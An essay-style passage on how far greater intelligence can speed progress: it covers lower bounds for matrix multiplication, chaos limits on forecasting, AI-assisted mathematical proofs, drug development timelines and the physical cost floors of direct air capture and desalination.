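Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, showed that no combination of these ingredients can get the exponent below 9/4. That left open whether a completely different method could. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that none can, which Maier (2026) outlines in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, one could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether every word in a list is different to a size that a separate proof shows is impossible.

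Aaronson found this more shocking than the faster method, because he had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field. The table shows what the exponents would mean for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns if nothing else affected the cost:

| | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 10¹² |
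| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best before autumn 2026 | 2.37 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ |
| The hope | 2 | 10⁸ |

In practice the new method would be far slower than the old ones at this size. Pass calls it "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would be faster only for matrices larger than anyone will ever use. So the result won't make AI cheaper to run.

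The floor does apply at ordinary sizes. OpenAI proved that multiplying any two n-by-n matrices by a general method takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million when n is 10,000. The school method uses a trillion, so no exact general method can cut the multiplications at that size by more than a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. For better software to improve AI by the 11 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues' method suggests, most of the gain has to come from needing fewer or smaller matrix multiplications. The proof doesn't rule that out, because it covers only exact answers for arbitrary matrices, and a model could use approximate answers or matrices that are mostly zeros.

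So people had missed a better method for half a century, as those who expect cheap solutions would predict. Many had also been looking for an even better method that doesn't exist. Before November, nobody could tell how much of the slow progress was due to human limitations and how much was because there was little left to find.

On the same evening, OpenAI settled a similar question about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about N log N steps for N data points. OpenAI proved that, for programs built from simple additions and scalings, the minimum number of steps grows as N times roughly the square root of log N. For a million data points, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the best possible method would be only about four or five times as fast as the standard one,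 ignoring constant factors. In this case, people had come quite close to the limit without AI.

### Why forecasts run out

More thinking helps even less when the missing ingredient is information about the present. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. If an error multiplies by g in each unit of time, an initial error d becomes d × gᵗ after time t. Once the error reaches some size D, the forecast is useless. This happens at

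t = ln(D/d) / ln g

Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely divides d by ten, which adds ln 10 / ln g to t. The next tenfold improvement adds the same amount of time, although it may be much harder to achieve.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example with a ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres. If the ball arrives a small distance x off course, it hits the curved surface at a point where the angle differs by at least x/R. The bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is off course by at least

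2 × L × x/R = 5x

So the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and each tenfold gain in precision adds at most about 1.4 bounces. The forecast fails when the error reaches about 2 centimetres, the radius of a disk:

| Error at the start | Bounces before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

From the first row to the last, precision improves a millionfold, but the forecast gets only about four times as long. It can't get much longer, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain the more precisely one fixes its position. No amount of intelligence would help, since the rules of the game are already simple and fully known. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes this argument about a machine with unlimited thinking and computing power that still has to obey the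 laws of physics, so the same limits apply to every weaker machine.

### Better hurricane forecasts

The weather is chaotic too, and forecasters usually put the limit for detailed predictions at about two weeks. If errors doubled every two days (an illustrative rate), measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would add 6.6 days to a forecast.

Yet AI has recently improved hurricane forecasts without better measurements. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and winds are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Past improvements of this size took roughly a decade. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms.

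Better measurements reduce the forecast errors that come from imprecise data, while better software and more compute reduce the errors in modelling how the weather will develop. Google DeepMind's model uses data on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, 100 times coarser than traditional models use. Experts had thought that fine detail was essential for predicting a storm's strength, and the company says nobody fully understands why the model does so well without it. Three-day forecasts had evidently not reached the limit set by chaos. At the illustrative rate above, errors need to be only about 30% smaller to give an extra day of warning, so it isn't surprising that a better model could provide one.

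DeepMind's model has also done well on storms that happened after its training. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September it had predicted the paths of the year's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start.

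Running many forecasts also helps forecasters deal with the chaos that remains. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, so DeepMind now runs 1,000 versions for each storm, up from 50 last year. If 30 of them show the storm suddenly strengthening before it reaches a city, officials can prepare for a 3% risk, which 50 versions could easily miss. Forecasters still can't know which version will come true, and even a perfect model would face a limit of about two weeks.

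### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger notes that good pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at parts of the table where its path is predictable, instead of trying to predict a dozen bounces. A reader commenting on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* makes the general point that the more control someone has over events, the less they need long-range forecasts.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another. It swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The essay also objects that if chaotic systems made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either, and they do. A critic would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. The hurricane model is evidence that they haven't, at least for weather.

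Our ability to control chaotic systems is also limited. Steering a hurricane would take vastly more energy than steadying a pendulum, and nobody can restart an economy from the same position to see whether a policy worked. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to any plan that depends on knowing exactly what will happen months ahead, but few of the solutions people want from AI need such forecasts. A vaccine works without anyone predicting who will be exposed to the virus, and a farmer who plants a crop that tolerates both drought and flood doesn't need to know next summer's weather.

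## What AI has solved so far, and where experiments set the pace

By December 2026, AI had solved many more famous problems in mathematics than in medicine. Much of the difference comes from how long it takes to check an answer. Computers can check even a very long proof within days, but a laboratory may need weeks to test a protein, and doctors need years to learn whether a drug helps patients. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for those results.

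### Proofs that a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function, which encode how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. It implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

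The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s on a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation has few solutions. He built a polynomial of degree d that has a zero at each of the N solutions, repeated m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

N ≤ d/m

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, so the method didn't carry over to the primes. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got past this. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a toy version of the problem and steered Claude towards a similar setting. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. From there, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced"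 him. Their timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, or 41 days.

So an expert chose the direction, at least at first. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this sets the proof apart from other recent AI results. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) relays a contrast with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

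Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the proof cost. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used. At 15 tokens a line, the finished code is about 250 million tokens, and writing it out once would cost around $6,000 at an assumed $25 per million tokens. The failed attempts must have cost far more. Understanding AI, the newsletter that published Williams, reported that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, which it solved in September.

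Alpöge and Claude also drafted a prose version, which passed 250,000 pages. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute is therefore withholding its $1 million prize until mathematicians understand the proof (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic*, 2026). Requiring that understanding is reasonable for a mathematics prize, but it would matter less for a solution to a practical problem, since doctors have often used medicines for decades before anyone knew how they worked.

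Google DeepMind's result of 2 December is easier to follow. Every whole number breaks into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we allow the square root of −5, for example, then

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

An object called the class group measures how badly factorisation fails in each system. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. One prediction covers the elements that give zero when five copies of the same element are added together. Across the systems built from square roots of negative numbers, a class group should contain exactly two such elements on average, counting zero itself. Mathematicians had already proved the version for three copies in 1971, but for five they couldn't even show that the average was finite.

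DeepMind's agents turned the problem about five into two linked problems about three. If an element x satisfies 5x = 0 and y = 2x, then 2y = 4x = −x. Conversely, if 2x = y and 2y = −x, then 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. The pair of equations is therefore equivalent to the original, but each involves only three terms (x, x and −y, for instance), and mathematicians already had good tools for equations with three terms. Counting the solutions was still hard, and the agents used a technique from another field, ergodic theory, to show that the errors cancel out.

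新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes the system, called Cogentic, in which several agents write proofs in parallel. One set of reviewers checks each draft, and another compares the drafts to find shared mistakes. Both assume that every step is wrong until someone proves it. When a draft fails, the system saves any part that holds up and records the failed approach. This partly addresses the worry that a million copies of one AI would have the same blind spots, though the reviewers run on the same model as the writers.

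Accounts differ on how much Carlo Pagano, the one outside mathematician, contributed. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the system worked under his guidance. According to 新智元, he understood the main idea only after the agents had finished the proof. He then generalised it to every odd prime and gave the generalised version to the agents, which used it to prove several further results. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) also credits the agents with the arguments. None of these accounts gives a cost.

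### Proteins that bind

A protein drug usually works by binding to another protein and blocking or activating it. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes how its general-purpose models designed proteins to bind to five chosen targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and pick candidates. When a laboratory made the proteins, about 11% bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

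That is a useful hit rate, but binding is only the first thing a drug has to do, and it comes in very different strengths. Chemists measure it by K, the concentration at which a drug occupies half of its targets. At concentration C it occupies

C / (C + K)

If a patient's blood contains 10 units of the drug, a protein with K = 1 occupies 91% of its targets and a protein with K = 1,000 occupies 1%. A laboratory can detect binding in both cases. Even a protein that binds tightly may attach to the wrong spot and change nothing, or attach to other proteins too. The body may break it down within minutes or attack it as foreign. The target may also turn out not to matter in the disease, which researchers often learn only from patients.

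### A drug in its last trial

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used one program to pick the protein TNIK as a target and another to design molecules that would block it. The company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, and made fewer than 80 molecules in that time.

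*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about equally common in all groups, though some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

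The difference of 119 millilitres is encouraging, since untreated patients often lose around 200 in a year. But the groups were very small, and combining their margins of error gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 millilitres for the difference, which just includes zero.

Insilico gave the first dose in the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, so the drug would reach patients in 2029 or 2030, about nine years after the company chose the molecule. If Insilico's AI had done its 18 months of work in an afternoon, the drug would still arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

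### Amodei's five limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei names five things that limit what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence:

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and machines take time to build.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can forecast a chaotic system far ahead.
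4. Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and ethics rule out some quick methods, such as giving untested drugs to people without their consent.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expects the first four of these limits to loosen with time, because intelligence can also be used to find ways around them, but the last is permanent. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or design trials that need fewer patients. This is a sensible way to think about the problem, but it doesn't supply a number. Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up in biology is a judgement about how fast the first four limits will loosen.

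### One drug from idea to approval

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimates how long each stage of drug development takes and how many projects pass it. The estimates are old, but the sequence of stages has hardly changed. The last column gives the factor from Amodei's list that seems to matter most.

| Stage | Years | Chance of passing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
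| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | Mostly intelligence |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 | 69% | Speed of the outside world |
| Phase 1, safety in a few dozen people | 1.5 | 54% | Speed, human constraints |
| Phase 2, first signs that it works | 2.5 | 34% | Complexity, lack of data |
| Phase 3, proof in many patients | 2.5 | 70% | Speed of the outside world |
| Approval | 1.5 | 91% | Human constraints |

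The total is 13.5 years. If AI did all the work of the first stage instantly, nine years would remain, so even perfect molecular design would save only a third of the time.

Greater intelligence could help more by preventing failures. Only 12% of the molecules that enter Phase 1 reach patients. The pass rate is lowest in Phase 2, where drugs often fail because blocking the target doesn't help against the disease. If AI chose targets well enough to double the Phase 2 pass rate, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs. AI hasn't done so yet. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 21 passes in 24 Phase 1 trials, far above the usual rate, but only 4 in 10 at Phase 2, which is about average. Ten trials are too few to settle the matter, but these results are what we would expect if AI were already good at chemistry and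 not much better than people at choosing targets.

Amodei argues that better drugs would also make trials faster, because trials are slow mainly when a drug barely works. The statistics support this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 × (s/d)²

patients in each group, where d is the effect and s is how much patients typically vary. In the rentosertib trial s was about 180 millilitres, so detecting an effect of 119 takes 37 patients per group, twice as many as there were. If the true effect is half as large, it takes 146. A drug that worked twice as well would need only about nine.

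Safety testing is harder to speed up this way. If a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be reasonably sure that a side effect strikes fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people and see no cases, however well the drug works. Slow diseases also take time to observe. Trials for lung fibrosis usually follow each patient for a year, and a trial of a drug against ageing might take decades.

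In the fastest case so far, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took about eleven months even though nearly everything went right. Governments paid for factories before the results came in, and the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers in the main trial fell ill within months to give a clear result. Of the first 196 to fall ill, only 11 had received the vaccine.

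### Kelly's objection to thinkism

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, called the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve big problems "thinkism". He was answering people who expected a superintelligence to defeat ageing soon after it appeared. Kelly argued that no mind could work out how the body ages just by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run the experiments, and the processes in cells can't be sped up. He accepted that AI would speed up science and that simulations would help. But simulations are fast because they leave things out, so people have to check them against the real thing.

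Kelly is right that the last step has to happen in the physical world, but he is less convincing on how much people could learn from data they already have. AlphaFold learned to predict 200 million protein structures from roughly 170,000 that laboratories had measured over half a century. It could not have learned this without those measurements, but they contained enough information to predict about a thousand times as many structures, and people hadn't managed to extract it.

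The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu turned a similar idea into a model in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into physical work, which changes the world, and intelligence, which makes the changes good ones. A simple version is the formula that Forethought applied to AI research, with physical work in place of compute and intelligence (I) in place of thinking. When p is negative and physical work stays at its starting level of 1, output again approaches a ceiling as I grows. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − p) in that formula:

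| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the intelligence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |

These elasticities are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the true one at anything like a thousandfold increase in intelligence. If it were 1 or above, there would be no ceiling. The model also assumes that physical capital grows much more slowly than AI, which is true today but would change if robots could build more robots.

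The formula is also poorly suited to cheap solutions, because it fixes in advance how much physical work a given result takes, and a good invention changes that amount. Oral rehydration, for example, let most cholera patients drink fluids instead of receiving them through a drip. A modeller would have to represent that discovery as a change in the formula, not as a larger value of I. The saturation model therefore works better as a forecast for an economy that keeps its present methods than as a limit on what new methods could achieve.

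### Getting more from experiments

People who expect faster progress have four main replies to Kelly. AI could replace some experiments with simulations, choose the rest more carefully, run many at once and have robots do the work.

Simulation has so far worked better for weather than for cells. DeepMind's hurricane model added a day of warning in 2026 without better measurements. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven AI models that predict what happens in a cell when researchers alter its genes. None did better than very simple rules, such as adding together the separate effects of two changes (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*). Biologists have no data on the cell comparable to the decades of consistent global records that weather forecasters have. So simulation will probably help most where people have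 already done a lot of measuring.

AI has made more progress in choosing experiments. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound their targets, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier methods of designing them from scratch. For a 90% chance of finding at least one design that binds, a laboratory has to test about 2,300 independent designs at a hit rate of 0.1%, but only 20 at OpenAI's 11%. The two companies had different targets and different kinds of protein, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but either rate would turn months of screening into a small job.

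Running experiments in parallel saves time only if they don't depend on each other. Imagine searching for the best of a million options, where each round of tests can show which part of the remaining options contains it. The search takes six rounds with 10 tests per round, two with 1,000, and one with a million. If a round lasts a month, the first hundredfold increase in testing saves four months and the next thousandfold increase saves one. However many tests are run, the search takes at least one round, which in a drug trial can last a year.

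Laboratories can already work on this scale with cells. A 2025 dataset called Tahoe-100M records how 50 cancer cell lines responded to about 1,100 drugs, measured in 100 million individual cells. In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory, had GPT-5 design mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the best one cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and the result covers only one protein.

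Robots can also get more data out of each experiment. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona et al., 2025) describes a laboratory that continuously changes a chemical mixture and measures it as it flows, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier designs in the same time. Chemistry suits this approach because many reactions take seconds or minutes. Running a robot all week instead of 40 hours gives about four times as much working time, but human cells in a dish still take about a day to divide.

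These results suggest that early research could become many times faster within a few years, at least in chemistry and work with cells, but they do much less to speed up the trials that take up most of a drug's development. One way to shorten trials is to measure an early sign of success, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting to see who lives longer. This worked well for HIV drugs but failed badly in the 1980s with two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors assumed the drugs were saving lives until a trial found that they more than doubled the death rate.

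### Which answers had people missed?

The Cohen–Lenstra proof is the clearest case of a solution people had overlooked. The step from 5x = 0 to a pair of simpler equations takes two lines of algebra, and the tools for the simpler equations had existed for years. Counting the solutions also took ingenuity, but once Pagano read the proof, he could extend the idea himself. The matrix multiplication method from October is similar, since Pass could construct a version of it within weeks.

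It is harder to say whether people overlooked the Riemann proof or could never have found it unaided. Few would have doubted the hypothesis itself. People probably missed the argument if it can be shortened to a few hundred pages, as Alpöge hopes, but if it stays enormous, it may be a kind of solution that only a machine would find. Earlier, in August, Anthropic's Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found an unexpected partial result about the zeta function.

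These proofs should make us give less weight to a failed human search. In the earlier example, a search with an 80% chance of success failed, which cut the chance that a cheap solution exists from 50% to 17%. If the search had only a 40% chance of success, its failure would cut that chance to 38%. It is also hard to judge how close a missing answer is. Forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and Mowshowitz reports that Claude itself put the chance of finding one in 40 days at 0.05%.

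The examples from biology are weaker. OpenAI's proteins were new, but specialised programs could already design binders. TNIK is more interesting, because researchers knew the protein from work on cancer but had paid little attention to it in lung fibrosis. If the Phase 3 trial succeeds, rentosertib will be a good example of a treatment that people had missed, though not necessarily a cheap one. A cheaper candidate came from Robin, a system built by the non-profit FutureHouse. In 2025 it proposed treating a common cause of blindness with ripasudil, an eye drop that Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. The drug helped retinal cells in a dish clear away debris, which is far from showing that it can save a patient's sight.

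Unlike number theory, where ideas were lacking, medicine has many more plausible treatments than researchers can afford to test, including old drugs that might work against new diseases. Some of these are probably cheap solutions, but nobody knows which. An AI that proposed a thousand more would only lengthen the queue unless it could also tell which treatments deserved a trial, and the Phase 2 results don't yet show that it can.

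## What makes a solution cheap to carry out

A treatment that passes every trial still has to reach patients, and each dose costs something to make and deliver. If finding a solution costs F, people use it N times, and each use costs c, then

cost per use = F/N + c

Suppose a drug costs $2 billion to develop and 100 million patients take it. Development then adds $20 to the cost of each treatment, which an AI would save if it did all the research for free. The AI would lower c, the cost of making and giving each treatment, only by finding a drug that was easier to make or give. The cost floor is the lowest possible c, and for some problems physics sets part of that floor exactly.

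### The least energy that removing carbon dioxide can take

Direct air capture, which filters carbon dioxide out of ordinary air, is a good test case because anyone can calculate the least energy it needs. About one molecule in 2,500 in the air is carbon dioxide. Collecting the gas in pure form means squeezing it into a 2,500th of the space it occupied, so the calculation is the same as for Landauer's piston. Halving the space around one molecule took kT ln 2. For a mole of gas (44 grams of carbon dioxide), the gas constant R replaces k:

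work = RT ln 2,500 = 8.314 × 300 × 7.82 ≈ 19,500 joules

Skeptical Science's *Direct Air Capture* gives almost the same figure, with 22,727 moles of carbon dioxide in a tonne. The minimum energy is therefore about 123 kilowatt-hours a tonne, or about $9 of electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. Compressing the gas to store it underground adds about half as much energy again.

The US National Academies note that carbon dioxide is about 300 times more dilute in air than in the exhaust of a coal power station. The minimum energy needed to capture a tonne depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so it is less than four times as high for air. Dilution affects the equipment more, since a plant has to handle at least 1.4 million cubic metres of air for every tonne it collects.

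### Why a tonne costs $1,000

*The inconvenient truth about direct air capture* (Jia and Kirk, 2026) reports that today's plants use 1,500 to 3,000 kilowatt-hours to capture a tonne of carbon dioxide. That is 12 to 24 times the thermodynamic minimum. Long-Innes and Struchtrup (2022) analysed a gas-powered design that would need 273 megawatts to capture a million tonnes a year and would waste 252 of them, making it 7.8% efficient.

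Better processes may be possible. S&P Global's *RepAir targets modular electrochemical CO2 capture to cut energy use* (2026) describes a start-up that says it needs 450 kilowatt-hours to capture a tonne of CO2 from industrial gas, which it has tested at a CO2 concentration of 1%. The theoretical minimum at that concentration is about 73 kilowatt-hours, so the claimed figure is about six times the minimum. A plant that captured CO2 from air at the same multiple of the minimum for air would use about 760 kilowatt-hours a tonne.

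But energy is a small part of the price. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, today's plants would spend $105 to $210 on energy for each tonne of CO2. The price at Climeworks, the Swiss company that runs the largest plant now operating, is near $1,000 a tonne (Jendrischik, 2026, *Kosten der CO2-Entnahme*). An AI that designed a perfectly efficient process and changed nothing else would cut that price by about a fifth at most.

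Much of the rest pays for equipment. Occidental Petroleum expected its Stratos plant in Texas to cost about $1.3 billion. If investors need a tenth of that back each year and the plant removes 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year as planned, the equipment costs about $260 a tonne, or $520 if the plant runs at half capacity.

Climeworks' Mammoth plant in Iceland opened in May 2024 with 12 of its 72 planned filter containers, which captured less CO2 than expected in the harsh weather. Jendrischik (2026), in *Climeworks Mammoth*, reports that engineers spent 18 months measuring and rebuilding, after which two of the containers worked as designed. The plant removed 675 tonnes of CO2 in the first half of 2026, up from 119 a year earlier, and its operating cost per tonne more than halved. A cleverer designer might have avoided some of the mistakes, but would still have needed to test the filters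 in Icelandic weather.

Climeworks says its next design will halve energy use, according to Trellis' *Climeworks unveils upgraded carbon capture tech*. Latitude Media reports that the company also expects to halve the cost of equipment and cut operation and maintenance by 70%. Suppose that today's $1,000 consists of $600 for equipment, $260 for operation and maintenance, and $140 for energy (an invented split). The new price would be

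300 + 78 + 70 = $448

That fits the company's target of $400 to $500 by the end of the decade. But these are projections, and ESG Today's *Climeworks Doubles CO2 Capture Performance at Iceland Carbon Removal Plant* says tests of the next generation at Mammoth won't begin until 2027.

AI might help most by finding a better material for filtering out carbon dioxide. In *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*, van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 800 papers and found no material that clearly works better in real conditions than amines, the nitrogen compounds that many filters use now. Several alternatives don't separate carbon dioxide well from water vapour. The reviewers think a better material could sharply reduce the cost, and there are far more possible materials than chemists have tried.

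### Forty billion tonnes a year

The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Removing all of it with the least energy physically possible would take about 4,900 terawatt-hours, or 17% of the electricity the world used in 2025. Removal plants as efficient as today's would need two to four times the world's electricity.

Generating the power would also take up land. If a square kilometre of solar farm in a sunny place produces 0.1 terawatt-hours a year, supplying the minimum energy would take 49,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Switzerland. At 2,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne, it would take 800,000 square kilometres, about the area of Turkey. In either case, the world would need 80,000 plants the size of Stratos.

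| Price per tonne | What it represents | Yearly cost of removing 40 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Climeworks now | $40 trillion |
| $450 | Its target for about 2030 | $18 trillion |
| $100 | A 90% fall from today's price | $4 trillion |
| $9 | Electricity at the physical minimum and nothing else | About $340 billion |

A 90% fall is plausible. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How to Foster a Direct Air Capture Cost ‘Miracle’* offers solar power as a model, since it has become over 90% cheaper in 20 years. But even at $100 a tonne, removing all emissions would cost several per cent of the world's economic output every year, so direct air capture would not be a cheap solution to climate change as a whole.

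Air capture could still be a good way to deal with the emissions that are hardest to avoid. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, air capture and facilities that burn crops or wood and bury the carbon dioxide remove a combined 2.7 billion tonnes in 2050. At $100 a tonne, that would cost $270 billion a year.

### Desalination and Vinding's argument

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that many important technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors, pumps, battery charging and power lines already waste only around a tenth of their energy, so the main way to get more from them is to build more. Vinding gives this as one of several reasons to doubt that AI will make the economy grow explosively.

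Desalination plants usually pump seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. A plant that turns half its seawater into fresh water needs at least 1.06 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water. Good plants use about 3, including pumping and cleaning, whereas plants in the 1970s used more than 10. Fresh water from a modern plant typically costs around 50 cents per cubic metre, and the minimum energy costs about 7 cents, so no design could make the water ten times cheaper unless electricity also became cheaper.

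Other technologies have far more room:

| Technology | Energy use today compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1.1 times |
| Seawater desalination | About 3 times |
| Direct air capture | 12 to 24 times |
| Computer chips | About 3 million times |

Vinding's examples are accurate but not typical of what people might want to improve. Motors and pumps are old technologies that use much of the world's electricity, so engineers have had the time and incentive to perfect them.

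Efficiency is also a poor guide to price. Solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now, according to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. Today's panels turn perhaps three times as much sunlight into electricity, so cheaper manufacturing accounts for more than a hundredfold of the fall in price. Someone in 1975 who knew only the maximum possible efficiency of a silicon panel would have failed to foresee nearly all of that fall.

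Vinding replies that cheaper manufacturing depends on better machines across many industries, and he doubts that greater intelligence alone would produce them quickly. Whether he is right depends largely on how much of the work in factories and on building sites AI could do.

### What robots could save

Robots would save little on the daily running of an air-capture plant. Latitude Media reports that Climeworks' Mammoth plant in normal operation needs one person in the control room and another checking equipment. If both posts are filled day and night, that is about 17,500 hours of work a year. Climeworks expects the finished plant to capture 20,000 to 22,000 tonnes a year, which works out to about 50 minutes of labour a tonne, or about $40 at $50 an hour. At Mammoth's current output, the figure is 13 hours a tonne, so getting the plant to work properly would save far more labour per tonne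 than replacing its operators afterwards.

Construction offers larger savings. Occidental began building Stratos in May 2023 and planned to start it up in late 2024, but now expects to start it at the end of 2026, as Hiar reports in *World’s largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026* (2026). Such delays are common. Frontier, which buys carbon removal in advance to help the industry grow, says many of its suppliers delivered late or fell short in 2025. If robots halved the cost of building a plant like Stratos, they would save $130 a tonne, and finishing sooner would also save interest.

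AI-run factories and mines could cut costs further, because the price of a fan or a steel beam includes the wages of everyone who helped make it. If machines did all that work, and made more machines, the price would fall towards the cost of energy, land and raw materials. The cost of air capture might then fall far below $100 a tonne. The cost of desalination would fall less, because energy is already a large part of it.

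Somebody still has to build the first robots and factories, and growth takes time. Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050*, note that air capture removed only 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Reaching a billion tonnes means growing 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings. They estimated how much capacity there would be in 2050 if the industry grew as fast as three older ones:

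| Growth like that of | Yearly growth | Middle estimate for 2050 | With strong government support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas | 4% | 20 million tonnes | 180 million |
| Ammonia production | 11% | 70 million tonnes | 600 million |
| Wind power | 20% | 250 million tonnes | 1,600 million |

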